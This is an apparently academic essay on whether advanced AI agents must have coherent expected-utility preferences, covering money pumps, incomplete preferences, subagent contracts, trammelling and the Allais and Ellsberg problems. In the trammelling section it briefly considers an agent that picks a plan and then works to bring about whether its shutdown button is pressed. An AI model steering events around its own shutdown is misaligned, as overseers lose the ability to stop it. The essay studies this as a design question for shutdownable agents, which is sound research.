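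Incomplete preferences are not the cause of such bad luck. In an example based on Petersen's, an agent can take A or go to a second choice, but wrongly believes that the second choice offers only B. It takes A, then discovers that it could have had A+. An agent with complete preferences that was indifferent between A and B could have made the same mistake. Petersen extends DSM to agents that discover new choices as they go, with the rule that they never pick an option if they know they could have had a better one earlier. Surprises can still narrow the options such an agent will choose from, which is one form of trammelling.

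### Irrational, or impossible to build?

Gustafsson's conclusion is about rationality, while the coherence argument is a prediction about machines. If his principles are correct, an agent that lets the past settle its choices is irrational, but it does not follow that nobody could build such an agent or that it would lose anything. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, argues that an engineer who wants an agent with incomplete preferences can accept that resolute choice (making a plan and sticking to it) may be irrational in Gustafsson's sense, because the design only requires that it be possible, which it clearly is.

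The coherence argument assumes only that advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies, and an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid these strategies by following a suitable rule. To predict that such an agent will still acquire complete preferences, a defender of the argument would need to show that advanced agents will obey Decision-Tree Separability. Avoiding losses gives them no reason to obey it, because obeying it exposes them to losses in these pumps.

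Thornley also considers an agent that notices the danger of money pumps and completes its preferences as a precaution. He answers that the agent could instead avoid the pumps by adopting a plan and keeping to it, so they give it no reason to change its preferences. This depends on whether its designers can train it to keep to its plans.

An agent might also need less memory if it completes its preferences. With complete and transitive preferences, it can ignore every option it has turned down, while an agent with gaps in its preferences has to remember some of those options, or at least its plan. If memory is scarce, or if training favours simple decision rules, agents with complete preferences might be more common. Whether they would be is an empirical question about training, which we can't answer with a money pump argument.

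## Subagents and the pressure to complete preferences

### Committees and markets

An agent with incomplete preferences may avoid every sure loss and still miss available gains. John Wentworth has argued both for and against the idea that these missed gains push such an agent towards complete preferences.

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, models an agent as a committee that orders pizza and changes its order only if no member objects. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about any other topping. The committee will swap plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both together. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms, or the reverse, because one member would object.

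Nobody can money-pump this committee. Each change it accepts leaves one member better off and none worse off, so no series of changes can bring it back to an earlier pizza with less money. Yet no utility function represents its preferences, because it has no preference between the two toppings but isn't indifferent between them either. A member who cares more about pepperoni than about a dollar would veto a swap to mushrooms even if the committee also got a dollar.

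Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite set of options. One way to build it is to have one member, or subagent, for each complete ranking that agrees with the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers A to B, every member does too. If the agent prefers neither, some members rank A higher and others rank B higher, so at least one member vetoes a swap in either direction. This is a multi-utility representation without lotteries. Wentworth left uncertainty as an open problem, but when the probabilities are known, the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok already provides the utility functions.

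His main real-world example is a financial market, where a trade needs the consent of the people making it. How a market responds to an offer depends on who owns what, which can't be worked out from prices alone. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares 2023) illustrates this with an example that contains a calculus error, but a corrected version makes the same point. Suppose Alice ranks bundles of p peppers and m mushrooms by p²m, and Bob ranks them by pm². In one market, Alice owns nearly everything, with 120 peppers and 20 mushrooms. In another, Bob owns nearly everything, with 30 peppers and 20 mushrooms. The price in both markets is 3 peppers per mushroom.

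An outsider now offers each market 60 peppers for 10 mushrooms. Alice's score would rise from 120² × 20 = 288,000 to 180² × 10 = 324,000, so the first market accepts. Bob's would fall from 30 × 20² = 12,000 to 90 × 10² = 9,000, so the second market refuses. An observer who saw only the prices would find no consistent preference between peppers and mushrooms.

### Missed gains

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that we should expect a capable system to take sure gains as well as avoid sure losses, and that a committee with vetoes sometimes passes up sure gains.

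Suppose one trade would take 1 pepper from Alice and give Bob 2 mushrooms, and another would take 2 mushrooms from Bob and give Alice 3 peppers. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, and Alice had then given Bob a pepper, each of them would have been a pepper better off.

Alice and Bob can gain by agreeing in advance, even if they can't pay each other. Suppose they will get one of two offers with equal probability. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If each vetoes the offer that costs them a dollar, neither gets anything. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each has an even chance of a million dollars and risks only a dollar.

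In the dialogue, Wentworth admits that this changes his view somewhat, but he doubts that it describes most real systems. There are no side payments between the pancreas and the thalamus, and people in financial markets coordinate badly. Soares agrees that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding sure losses, but he expects very capable AI systems to do both.

### The pizza contract

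In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) develop Soares's argument, and Wentworth withdraws his earlier claim that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies. Their example is another shared pizza, with these utilities for John and David.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so together they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings.

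Wentworth and Lorell imagine several random offers, but one offer is enough to show how a contract helps. Suppose John and David will start with either a mushroom or an anchovy pizza. If they have mushroom, someone will offer them anchovy, and if they have anchovy, someone will offer them pepperoni. They can agree to waive their vetoes before they know which pizza they will start with.

| Chance of starting with mushroom | Agreement | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
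|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | None | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1/2 | Both waive | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1/4 | None | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 1/4 | Both waive | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 1/4 | John waives; David waives with probability 1/3 | 1.5 | 2.75 |

If the chances are equal, both gain by waiving. The pair then behaves as if it had a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last.

When they are more likely to start with anchovy, the same agreement hurts David, because he gives up anchovy more often than he gains it. Randomising solves this. If they start with anchovy 3/4 of the time and David waives his veto with probability 1/3, they move from anchovy to pepperoni a quarter of the time (3/4 × 1/3) and from mushroom to anchovy a quarter of the time. The overall chance of anchovy stays at 3/4, and the 1/4 chance of mushroom becomes a 1/4 chance of pepperoni. Anyone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom benefits,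 whatever utilities they assign.

### Strongly incomplete preferences

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if there are options A, B and C such that the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. This amounts to having a preferential gap, because the agent has no preference between A and C and still has none when A is replaced with the better option B.

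The first is that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences can always gain by completing them, perhaps at random. Suppose it adds a preference for C over A with probability p, and a preference for B over C with probability q. Raising p makes C more frequent, and raising q makes it less frequent. If setting both probabilities to 1 makes C rarer than it was originally, the agent can lower q until C returns to its original frequency. If it makes C more common, the agent can lower p instead. Either way, B replaces some of A.

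The second claim is that preferences without strong incompleteness fit a utility function. Suppose the agent has no preference between X and Y, or between Y and Z. Then it has none between X and Z, because if it preferred one to the other, Y would have a gap with both, which is strong incompleteness. The options therefore fall into groups of ties, and numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function.

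Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent with them will want to commit itself to more complete ones. But their utility function only ranks outcomes. As a commenter on their post pointed out, they would also need the other axioms to get expected utility.

Another commenter noticed that the randomised contract can still miss gains. If John and David start with mushroom and are offered anchovy and then pepperoni, they always accept anchovy but move on to pepperoni only a third of the time. The reply was that the contract need not be the best one, because it only has to show that an agent with preference gaps can do better than it does now.

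### What could prevent a deal

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch and list several ways it could fail. For example, the members might disagree about which offers are coming. If John is 90 per cent sure that they will start with mushroom, and David is 90 per cent sure that they will start with anchovy, each mainly expects the offer he dislikes. No probabilities of waiving will then attract both. Bets or insurance might make the deal work for both, since people with different beliefs can also gain by betting.

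The value of a topping can also change. Mushroom pizza is worth having if vegetarians are likely to offer sausage pizza in exchange, but it is worth less as time runs out or if few vegetarians turn up. A contract that fixes a ranking in advance may then become bad, so the members would have to agree on a policy that responds to new information.

A third difficulty is that the members look ahead when they sign the contract but ignore future offers when they vote on each trade. This would be strange in a person, but it makes more sense if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences of an agent that then acts without foresight.

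Finally, the members may fail to agree on terms. In the case with a 1/4 chance of mushroom, the contract could have John waive his veto and David waive his with some probability. Neither does worse than with no contract if that probability is anywhere from 1/6 to 2/3, but John wants 2/3 and David wants 1/6. Adding up their utilities would not settle this, because the scale of each utility function is arbitrary. Soares thinks the members would also need some shared idea of fairness, such as giving each a result halfway between his best and worst deals, which here would mean a probability of 5/12.

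A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* also cited the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem from economics. Under this theorem, if a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, in many cases no voluntary scheme without an outside subsidy can guarantee that they trade whenever both would gain. Subagents within one AI might keep less information private from each other, so this obstacle might matter less for them than for markets.

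### Looking ahead without a contract

Thornley objects that the argument refutes only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences. The committee's rule is to compare each offer with what it has now and ignore what might come later. Thornley had already criticised this rule using the single-sweetening money pump. An agent that has A can swap it for B and then swap B for A+. The rule makes the agent refuse the first swap, so it keeps A when it could have had A+.

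An agent that looks ahead doesn't need a contract to avoid this. In his comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley proposes a rule he calls Caprice. The agent rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on all of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. It then chooses freely among the rest. With mushroom as A, anchovy as B and pepperoni as A+, the agent accepts the anchovy and then either keeps it or trades it for pepperoni, so it never ends up with mushroom. But if mushroom and anchovy are the only options, it may choose either, so its preferences remain incomplete.

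Thornley argues that an agent that doesn't look ahead won't notice that it could have had A+, so the missed gain gives it no reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth replied that an agent can look ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley answers by treating the first swap as a gamble. Suppose the agent has mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, which it may then be able to swap for pepperoni. If the chance of being offered the second swap is 1/2 and the agent would take it, John's expected utility stays at 2 and David's rises from 1 to 2.5, so Caprice requires the first swap. If the chance is only 1/4, John's expected utility falls to 1.5 while David's rises to 2.75. The agent then has a preferential gap between the gamble and the mushroom pizza, so refusing the swap isn't a mistake by its own standards.

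Some critics of this reply would still call refusing a mistake, because accepting might lead to a topping the agent likes more than mushroom and never leads to one it likes less. But always ignoring possible results on which the agent has no preference leads to cycles, as Francis and Gustafsson's three gambles show.

This leaves the case of a far-sighted designer who sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that such a designer could sometimes gain by completing the agent's preferences. But this differs from the claim in the coherence argument, and a designer who wants the agent's preferences to be incomplete can leave them that way.

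Completing the preferences may not help. Suppose that half the time, the agent can get A+ only by first choosing B, and the other half, it can get B+ only by first choosing A. It then misses a gain half the time whether it always chooses A, always chooses B or mixes the two. If the first case comes up 60 per cent of the time, an agent that always chooses B still misses a gain 40 per cent of the time, while one with foresight would miss none.

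The committee is only one model of incomplete preferences. An agent's preferences might instead be incomplete because it has not finished working them out, in which case it may have no subagents who could make a contract. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen distinguished an agent built out of subagents from a single agent with incomplete preferences. Wentworth suggested that the single agent would commit itself to whatever its imagined subagents would agree on, but said he had never worked through the mathematics. Petersen asked for an example of a commitment that an agent using Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) would strictly prefer to what it already does. His results rule out such a commitment in the cases they cover, because the agent already avoids every plan that it knows to be worse than another.

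### Trammelling

Even if an agent has no reason to complete its preferences, its rule for avoiding losses might eventually make it behave as if they were complete, because each option it turns down restricts what it may choose later. Petersen calls this trammelling.

He argues that no trammelling occurs if the agent knows what choices and chance events lie ahead. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will get there. But it is only carrying out an arbitrary choice, and the water was just as acceptable when it set off.

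The case is different when an agent doesn't foresee an option. Suppose it chooses B over A+, expecting no further choices, and then discovers that it can swap B for A. It will always refuse, because it has already turned down A+, which it prefers to A. It now reliably chooses B over A, even though it has a preferential gap between them.

Petersen proves two limits on this process, both for cases without chance events. If the agent discovers new choices but no new outcomes, no trammelling occurs. If new outcomes appear, some freedom remains, provided that the outcomes fall into classes such that the agent can compare two outcomes if and only if they are in the same class. The best outcomes of different classes then never rule each other out, however many choices the agent faces.

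The second result does not cover many ordinary gaps. Someone with a gap between an egg and an album may still prefer the egg with a million dollars to the album. These three options then don't fall into separate classes, because the egg with the money is comparable with both of the others. Petersen's limit applies to gaps that no improvement can close, which a designer might aim for but people seldom have.

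Wentworth mainly objects to the claim that foreseen choices cause no trammelling. He thinks Petersen's approach "frontloads all the trammelling", since the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If someone presses the agent's shutdown button in one plan and nobody does in another, Wentworth fears that the agent will pick one plan and then work to bring it about. Petersen replies that the agent's preferences have not changed. An agent that picks B from A, A+ and B might pick A+ if it faced the same choice again. He adds that Thornley's proposal for shutdown includes further conditions on how the agent acts.

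Both descriptions fit the same behaviour. Petersen describes the options that the agent's preferences allow, and Wentworth describes what the agent does after choosing one. To predict a single agent over its lifetime, we mostly need to know what it does after choosing, and the mathematics gives considerable support to Wentworth's account of that.

### One set of weights

Consider the pizza case again, with equal chances of starting with mushroom and anchovy. There are four possible plans.

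| Plan | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every swap | 1.5 | 2 |
| Swap mushroom for anchovy, but keep anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Keep mushroom, but swap anchovy for pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept either swap | 2 | 2.5 |

Accepting either swap is better for both than refusing every swap. None of the other three plans is dominated.

We can combine the two utility functions by giving John's a weight of w and David's a weight of 1 − w. Mushroom then gets 1 + w, pepperoni 2 + w and anchovy 3 − 2w. If w is below 1/3, anchovy ranks highest, and the second plan is best. If w is between 1/3 and 2/3, anchovy ranks between the other two, and the agent should accept either swap. If w is above 2/3, anchovy ranks lowest, and the third plan is best. No weight makes it best to refuse every swap, because anchovy would have to rank at least as high as pepperoni and no higher than mushroom, which always ranks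 below pepperoni.

So each undominated plan is one that some expected utility maximiser could choose. This holds for any finite number of plans and utility functions, as long as the agent can also choose between plans at random. The geometric proof of Wald's complete class theorem also works here, with utility functions u₁ to uₙ in place of states. For any undominated plan, it gives non-negative weights w₁ to wₙ such that no available plan has a higher value of w₁EU₁ + … + wₙEUₙ. Expected utility is an average, so this weighted sum equals the expected utility of the single function w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ, and the plan maximises that expected utility.

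Without randomisation, the result can fail, as it did for the option that scored (4, 4) against (10, 0) and (0, 10). But an agent that follows DSM and can toss coins always carries out a plan that maximises one weighted sum. Someone watching it handle a single problem could not tell it from an expected utility maximiser.

This is a better argument for completion than the contract argument because it requires only an agent that compares whole plans and avoids dominated ones. It doesn't require bargaining, a veto rule or literal subagents.

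### Different weights for different problems

Such an agent might still use different weights in different problems. In the earlier example, a career in law (A) scores (3, 1), the same career with a higher salary (A+) scores (3.1, 1.1), and a career in music (B) scores (1, 3). The agent might choose A over B today and B over A+ tomorrow. Each choice maximises some weighted sum, but no single utility function fits both, because it would have to rank A at least as high as B, B at least as high as A+, and A+ above A. If these are separate problems, the agent violates none of its preferences, yet it has no utility function in the sense the coherence argument needs.

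The answer changes if the agent plans for both problems together. Suppose it knows that it will face one of them, with equal probability. Planning to choose A in the first and B in the second gives expected scores of (2, 2), while planning to choose B in the first and A+ in the second gives (2.05, 2.05). The second plan therefore dominates the first. It also dominates tossing a coin in each problem, which gives (2.025, 2.025).

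This is a version of Hare's coin toss. Both plans give an even chance of law and of music, but only the second includes the higher salary. The argument therefore relies only on stochastic dominance, which holds even in Lederman's theory. Someone who thinks the agent may take either of Hare's boxes can still resist the argument.

The agent also can't keep its options open by choosing its weights at random. In the pizza case, tossing a coin between the second and third plans gives John 1.75 and David 2.25 on average, while accepting either swap gives them 2 and 2.5.

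An agent that assigned a probability to every problem it might face, and made one plan for all of them, would therefore have to use the same weights throughout. If the agent's gaps are wide, varying the weights could lose it a lot. If the improved law career scored (4.9, 2.9), the agent would still have a gap between it and music, but the better plan would now score (2.95, 2.95) instead of (2, 2).

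Few agents plan on this scale. An agent that deals with problems as they arise, or meets options it had never imagined, has no overall plan that its choices could undermine. Even an agent with such a plan could have started with many different sets of weights. Two copies with the same preferences could settle on different weights and behave very differently, so we could not deduce from their preferences which utility function either would appear to maximise.

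### Complete counterparts

A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences differs little from an expected utility maximiser, because it lacks only a rule for choosing between options when it is nearly indifferent, and any such rule would lead to much the same behaviour. A related claim is that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, there could be an equally capable one with complete preferences.

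The claim about capability is easy to support if a finite set of utility functions represents the agent's preferences. Adding these functions with positive weights gives a single utility function of the kind Aumann wanted. An agent that maximises it never chooses an option when the original agent would prefer another available one, so it does at least as well by the original agent's standards.

But the two agents need not behave alike, because a preferential gap is not a near-tie. In the pizza case, an agent that gives John's utilities a weight of 0.1 always ends up with anchovy, while one that gives them 0.9 never does. The existence of a complete counterpart also doesn't show that the original agent would turn into it. The original may have no reason to prefer the change, since it can already avoid dominated plans.

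The agent may also have no reason to resist having its gaps filled. An agent that prefers X to Y usually has a reason to protect that preference, because if it came to prefer Y, it would make choices it now regards as bad. Thornley concedes that this reason does not obviously apply to gaps. If an agent with a gap between X and Y came to prefer X, it would choose X, which it already regarded as acceptable. He mentions an argument by Tim L. Williamson that filling a gap would often lead to bad choices between other options, but was not convinced by the short version he had read. Thornley calls this possible lack of a reason a serious limitation. He suggests training agents to value keeping their current pattern of preferences, but would not want to rely on that.

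## Transitivity, independence and continuity

An expected utility maximiser has to satisfy all four axioms, so the coherence argument also needs transitivity, independence and continuity. Gustafsson defends each of them in *Money-Pump Arguments*, but his arguments for the versions that the theorem uses all assume completeness. If his money pump for completeness fails, these arguments also fail as they stand. Even an agent with complete preferences might be able to violate one of the other axioms without losing anything.

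### Cyclic preferences and foresight

The job candidate who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A can avoid the dean's simple money pump by looking ahead. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answer this objection by moving the fee to the start. The candidate holds A and knows that the dean will make up to three offers. Accepting any offer ends the dealings.

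1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

At offer 3, the candidate would take C. So at offer 2 they are choosing between B and C, and they take B. At offer 1, they are choosing between B and A less $20. They prefer A to B even after paying the fee, so they pay $20 for a contract they already had.

In an earlier pump that Rabinowicz designed against agents with foresight, the dean repeats every offer that the candidate refuses. That pump works only if the candidate expects to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. The new pump doesn't need this assumption, because at each step the choice found by backward induction ends the dealings.

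However, the new pump fails against a myopic candidate, who refuses to pay for A, refuses B because they prefer A, and then gets C for free. Gustafsson's later paper in *Mind*, "A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated", targets all these agents with one pump. The article illustrates cyclic preferences with an impossible staircase on which A looks higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

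A resolute candidate could keep A, but only by refusing C, which they prefer to A. Gustafsson made a similar point in 2013 without using trades. If someone with cyclic preferences must choose one of A, B and C, they will prefer another option to whichever one they pick.

Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, objects that someone's preferences between pairs of options don't settle what they prefer when choosing among three. In an example from John Broome, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering and home to Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to home, because staying at home to avoid the mountains would be cowardly. Offered all three, he can happily choose Rome. Maurice's preferences may not be cyclic, since being a coward at home differs from just being at home. Levy replies that even without such a difference, someone can rank an option differently when it has two alternatives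 rather than one. This defends cyclic preferences only for agents whose rankings change with the options on offer.

### Ties that don't line up

Transitivity also rules out some preferences that contain no cycle of strict preference. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, someone who cares only about taste can't distinguish coffee with one lump of sugar from coffee with two, or two lumps from three, so they are indifferent between the coffees in each pair. But they can distinguish one lump from three, and they prefer three.

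Gustafsson turns these preferences into a cycle by adding small charges. If any charge breaks a tie, and two cents is too little to outweigh the taste of the extra sugar, the person has these preferences:

- one lump over two lumps less 1 cent;
- two lumps less 1 cent over three lumps less 2 cents;
- three lumps less 2 cents over one lump.

The dean's three offers then work as before. Someone might deny that a cent breaks the tie between one lump and two. Gustafsson answers that such a "tie" is no different in practice from a preferential gap, so a version of his four-offer pump applies to it. This part of the argument for transitivity therefore depends on the argument for completeness.

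He also has an argument without charges. Consider three gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| G₂ | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| G₃ | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

G₁ is better than G₂ in state 1 and equally good in the other two states. In the same way, G₂ is better than G₃ in state 3, and G₃ is better than G₁ in state 2. An agent that prefers a gamble when it is better in one state and at least as good in the rest therefore has cyclic preferences over the gambles.

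### The Allais choices

The best-known challenge to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. It involves four lotteries.

| Lottery | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L₂ | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L₃ | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L₄ | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L₁ to L₂ because they don't want to risk missing out on a guaranteed million. But they prefer L₄ to L₃ because they will probably get nothing either way and L₄ has a much larger prize.

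No utility function fits both preferences. If we set u($0) = 0, preferring L₁ to L₂ requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.1 × u($5 million), and preferring L₄ to L₃ requires it to be smaller. The two pairs differ only in the last column, where both lotteries in each pair give the same prize. According to independence, that shared prize should not affect which lottery is preferred.

The leading theory that allows these choices is risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defends in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). For a gamble that gives the better of two outcomes with probability p, the formula is

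REU = u(worse) + r(p) · [u(better) − u(worse)].

The function r rises from 0 to 1 and expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight than expected utility does to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. With more than two outcomes, we start with the worst outcome's utility and add each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least as well as the better one.

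Suppose r(p) = p², and $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Then:

- L₁ scores 1, and L₂ scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901.
- L₃ scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and L₄ scores 0.1² × 2 = 0.02.

This agent makes both Allais choices. Its preferences violate independence, but they are complete, transitive and continuous, and it always prefers a gamble that stochastically dominates another.

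### Paying to change the plan

A dealer can turn this violation into a loss by splitting the choice between L₁ and L₂ into two stages. The agent starts with L₁, so it will get $1 million whichever of 100 numbers the dealer draws. It knows the dealer will make up to two offers.

1. Before the draw, the agent may pay $1 to make the dealer leave without offering any trades.
2. If the agent refuses and the number is between 1 and 11, the dealer says so, without giving the exact number. The agent may then pay $2 to swap its million for a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

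Before the draw, the agent would rather keep the million than plan to swap, because planning to swap amounts to choosing L₂ and sometimes paying a fee. But if it learns that the number is between 1 and 11, it prefers the gamble, which now scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, while the million scores 1.

| Agent | Before the draw | If the number is 1 to 11 | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Refuses to pay, planning to keep the million | Pays $2 to swap | L₂, less $2 if it swaps |
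| Sophisticated | Foresees the swap and pays $1 | Gets no offer | $999,999 for certain |
| Resolute | Refuses to pay, planning to keep the million | Refuses to swap | $1 million for certain |

The sophisticated agent ends up a dollar worse off in every case than if it had refused both offers. The naive agent may get $5 million, so it doesn't lose for certain. But Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, describe a scheme that would make it lose for certain too. If the agent starts with L₂, the dealer first sells it L₁ for a dollar and then makes the second offer above. Whatever the number, the agent ends up with at least a dollar less than L₂ would have paid.

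Some people who make the Allais choices would still prefer a certain $1 million after hearing that the number is between 1 and 11. The dealer can take money from them with the other pair of lotteries, where every number above 11 pays nothing. They start with L₄ and pay in advance to prevent themselves from swapping a 10/11 chance of $5 million for a certain $1 million if they hear that the number is between 1 and 11.

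### Whether past risks count

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond used decision trees to defend expected utility. His main premise, which he called consequentialism, is roughly that a series of choices is acceptable exactly when the agent could accept the corresponding plan in a single choice among all the plans. He applied this to the whole tree and to each later part of it. An agent with Allais preferences cannot satisfy the premise, because it keeps the million in a single choice among plans but swaps if it treats the second stage as a fresh decision.

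Mark Machina, another economist, replied in 1989 that such an agent should not treat the second stage as a fresh decision. If it cares about the overall pattern of risk, the prizes it might have won are still relevant after the draw. He gave the example of a mother who has one treat for two children and would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either child. This preference violates independence. If she ignored the past, she would want to toss again after each toss, so neither child would ever get the treat. She stops after one toss because the children have already had an equal chance.

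A defender of independence can say that the mother cares about fairness, so a treat given after a fair toss is a different outcome from a treat given without one. It is harder to say that an outcome is different because the agent ran a risk and survived it. Gustafsson would treat caring about that past risk as a version of the sunk-cost fallacy.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice as a way to avoid money pumps. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives two replies, depending on what resoluteness involves. If the agent still prefers the gamble but refuses it to keep to its plan, it acts irrationally at that moment. If it changes its preferences to fit its plan, the money-pump argument has succeeded, because the original preferences were the problem.

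Which description is right hardly matters for predicting behaviour, because either way the agent keeps its million for free and, in a separate choice, still takes L₄ over L₃. No utility function fits both choices. If an agent picks a whole plan by risk-weighted expected utility and then carries it out, it never follows a stochastically dominated plan. So violating independence doesn't make an agent liable to follow dominated strategies if it can stick to its plans.

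But this agent, unlike the owner of the Fabergé egg, has to turn down something it now prefers. Whether advanced AI systems will be able to do this depends on how people build them. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* mentions that AI alignment researchers often discuss an informal version of resolute choice under the name "updatelessness".

### Bets on unknown chances

Daniel Ellsberg raised a related problem about unknown probabilities. One urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and another contains them in an unknown ratio. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn, whether they are betting on red or on black. No probability for the unknown urn fits both preferences, because red and black would each need a probability below one half. Ellsberg denied that such people throw away utility, but Elga and Gustafsson argue that they do if their preferences are complete and transitive.

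Suppose someone draws a ball from each urn and will tell the agent only whether the colours match. If they match, the two bets on red pay in the same cases, so the agent no longer prefers the known urn. If the colours differ, the agent must rank either the known urn's red bet higher or the unknown urn's at least as high.

- If it ranks the unknown urn's red bet at least as high, its preference for betting on red from the known urn disappears whatever it learns.
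- If it ranks the known urn's red bet higher, it must also prefer the unknown urn's black bet to the known urn's, because when the colours differ, red from one urn means black from the other. Its preference for betting on black from the known urn then disappears whatever it learns.

Suppose the agent holds a bet that pays $99 on red from the known urn, and knows that after learning whether the colours match, it can swap this for a $100 bet on red from the unknown urn. It would swap at that point, but now it prefers the bet on the known urn. It will therefore accept a $98 bet on the known urn to avoid the information and the offer, although it could have kept the $99 bet for free.

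This argument requires completeness. If the agent could have a preferential gap between the two bets when the colours differ, it would not have to give up either preference. Elga and Gustafsson rely on Gustafsson's separate money pumps to deal with agents whose preferences are incomplete.

### Continuity and absolute constraints

An agent violates continuity if no amount of money would persuade it to accept any chance, however small, of killing someone. Gustafsson's money pump starts by giving such an agent a good outcome with a tiny chance of the terrible one. The agent will pay the same fee to remove that chance however small it is, so the dealer can collect the fee while almost certainly giving nothing in return.

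This is almost a money pump, but the agent gets rid of the risk in return for its fee. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore needs an extra principle, which prohibits paying a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of getting anything back. Gustafsson concedes that this may be less plausible than the ban on paying for what one could have kept for free. He also mentions a rule that compares lotteries by their chances of the worst outcome, then by their chances of the next worst, and so on. This rule satisfies the other three axioms, and no money pump can inflict a sure loss on an agent that follows it.

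His remaining objection is that an agent that cares infinitely more about one thing than about money would pay any finite sum to make that thing even slightly more likely, which he considers fanatical. But someone who thinks that no sum of money could justify a killing may accept this implication.

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) proposes training AI systems to have such constraints. The agent first compares actions by how far it expects them to violate its duties, and uses expected value only to break ties. This rule is safe from money pumps because it uses an expectation at each level, so the plan that is best at the start is still best at every later point the agent might reach. The agent therefore never has a reason to change its plan, and doesn't need to be resolute.

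In practice, however, ties would be rare, because even driving to the supermarket carries a small risk of killing someone. Expected value would then almost never affect the agent's choices. Barrington therefore has the agent round its expected duty violations, so that very small risks count as zero. This restores continuity in ordinary cases but violates independence, as the following example shows.

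Ronnie has a duty not to kill, but no duty to save lives. He is aiming a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will let many other people die. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. If Ronnie knew which chamber was loaded, he wouldn't pull the trigger in either case. But he doesn't know, so if he rounds his 1 per cent risk of killing Amber to zero, he will pull it for the chance to save many lives.

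Barrington claims that such agents will face no pressure to become expected value maximisers. That is plausible for agents that don't round. But an agent that rounds would pay to avoid finding out which chamber is loaded, so it needs some of the same resoluteness as an agent with Allais preferences. It might also split a large risk into many small ones and round each to zero. To prevent this, Barrington suggests that the agent round more finely once it has taken some risks. Its choices would then depend on its past.

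### Without completeness

If we no longer assume completeness, only weaker forms of the three axioms have support. For transitivity, the weaker form is a condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one:

if X₁ ≽ X₂ ≽ … ≽ Xₙ, then not Xₙ ≻ X₁.

For complete preferences, Suzumura consistency is the same as transitivity. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C but not A ≽ C, completeness implies that C ≻ A, which creates a forbidden cycle. But if an agent prefers A to B and B to C and has a gap between A and C, its preferences are Suzumura consistent without being transitive. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* explains that preferences are Suzumura consistent exactly when they can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking. In this example, ranking A above C gives such an extension.

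Under certainty, Suzumura consistency is enough to block every pump that is forcing in Petersen's sense. The agent's preferences would compel every trade from A to A− only if the agent preferred each new option to the last. Since the agent also prefers A to A−, its preferences would then form a cycle, which Suzumura consistency rules out. Gustafsson's arguments for Suzumura consistency don't rely on completeness, but they do rely on the assumption either that small charges break ties or that the agent follows the dominance principle he applies to the three gambles.

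The weaker form of independence requires only that an agent which prefers X to Y does not prefer a chance of Y to the same chance of X when the rest of the lottery is the same. The two-stage pump supports this without assuming completeness. An agent with Allais preferences might avoid that pump by having a preferential gap between the certain $1 million and the 10/11 chance of $5 million, but Gustafsson adapts another pump from Howard Raiffa for this case.

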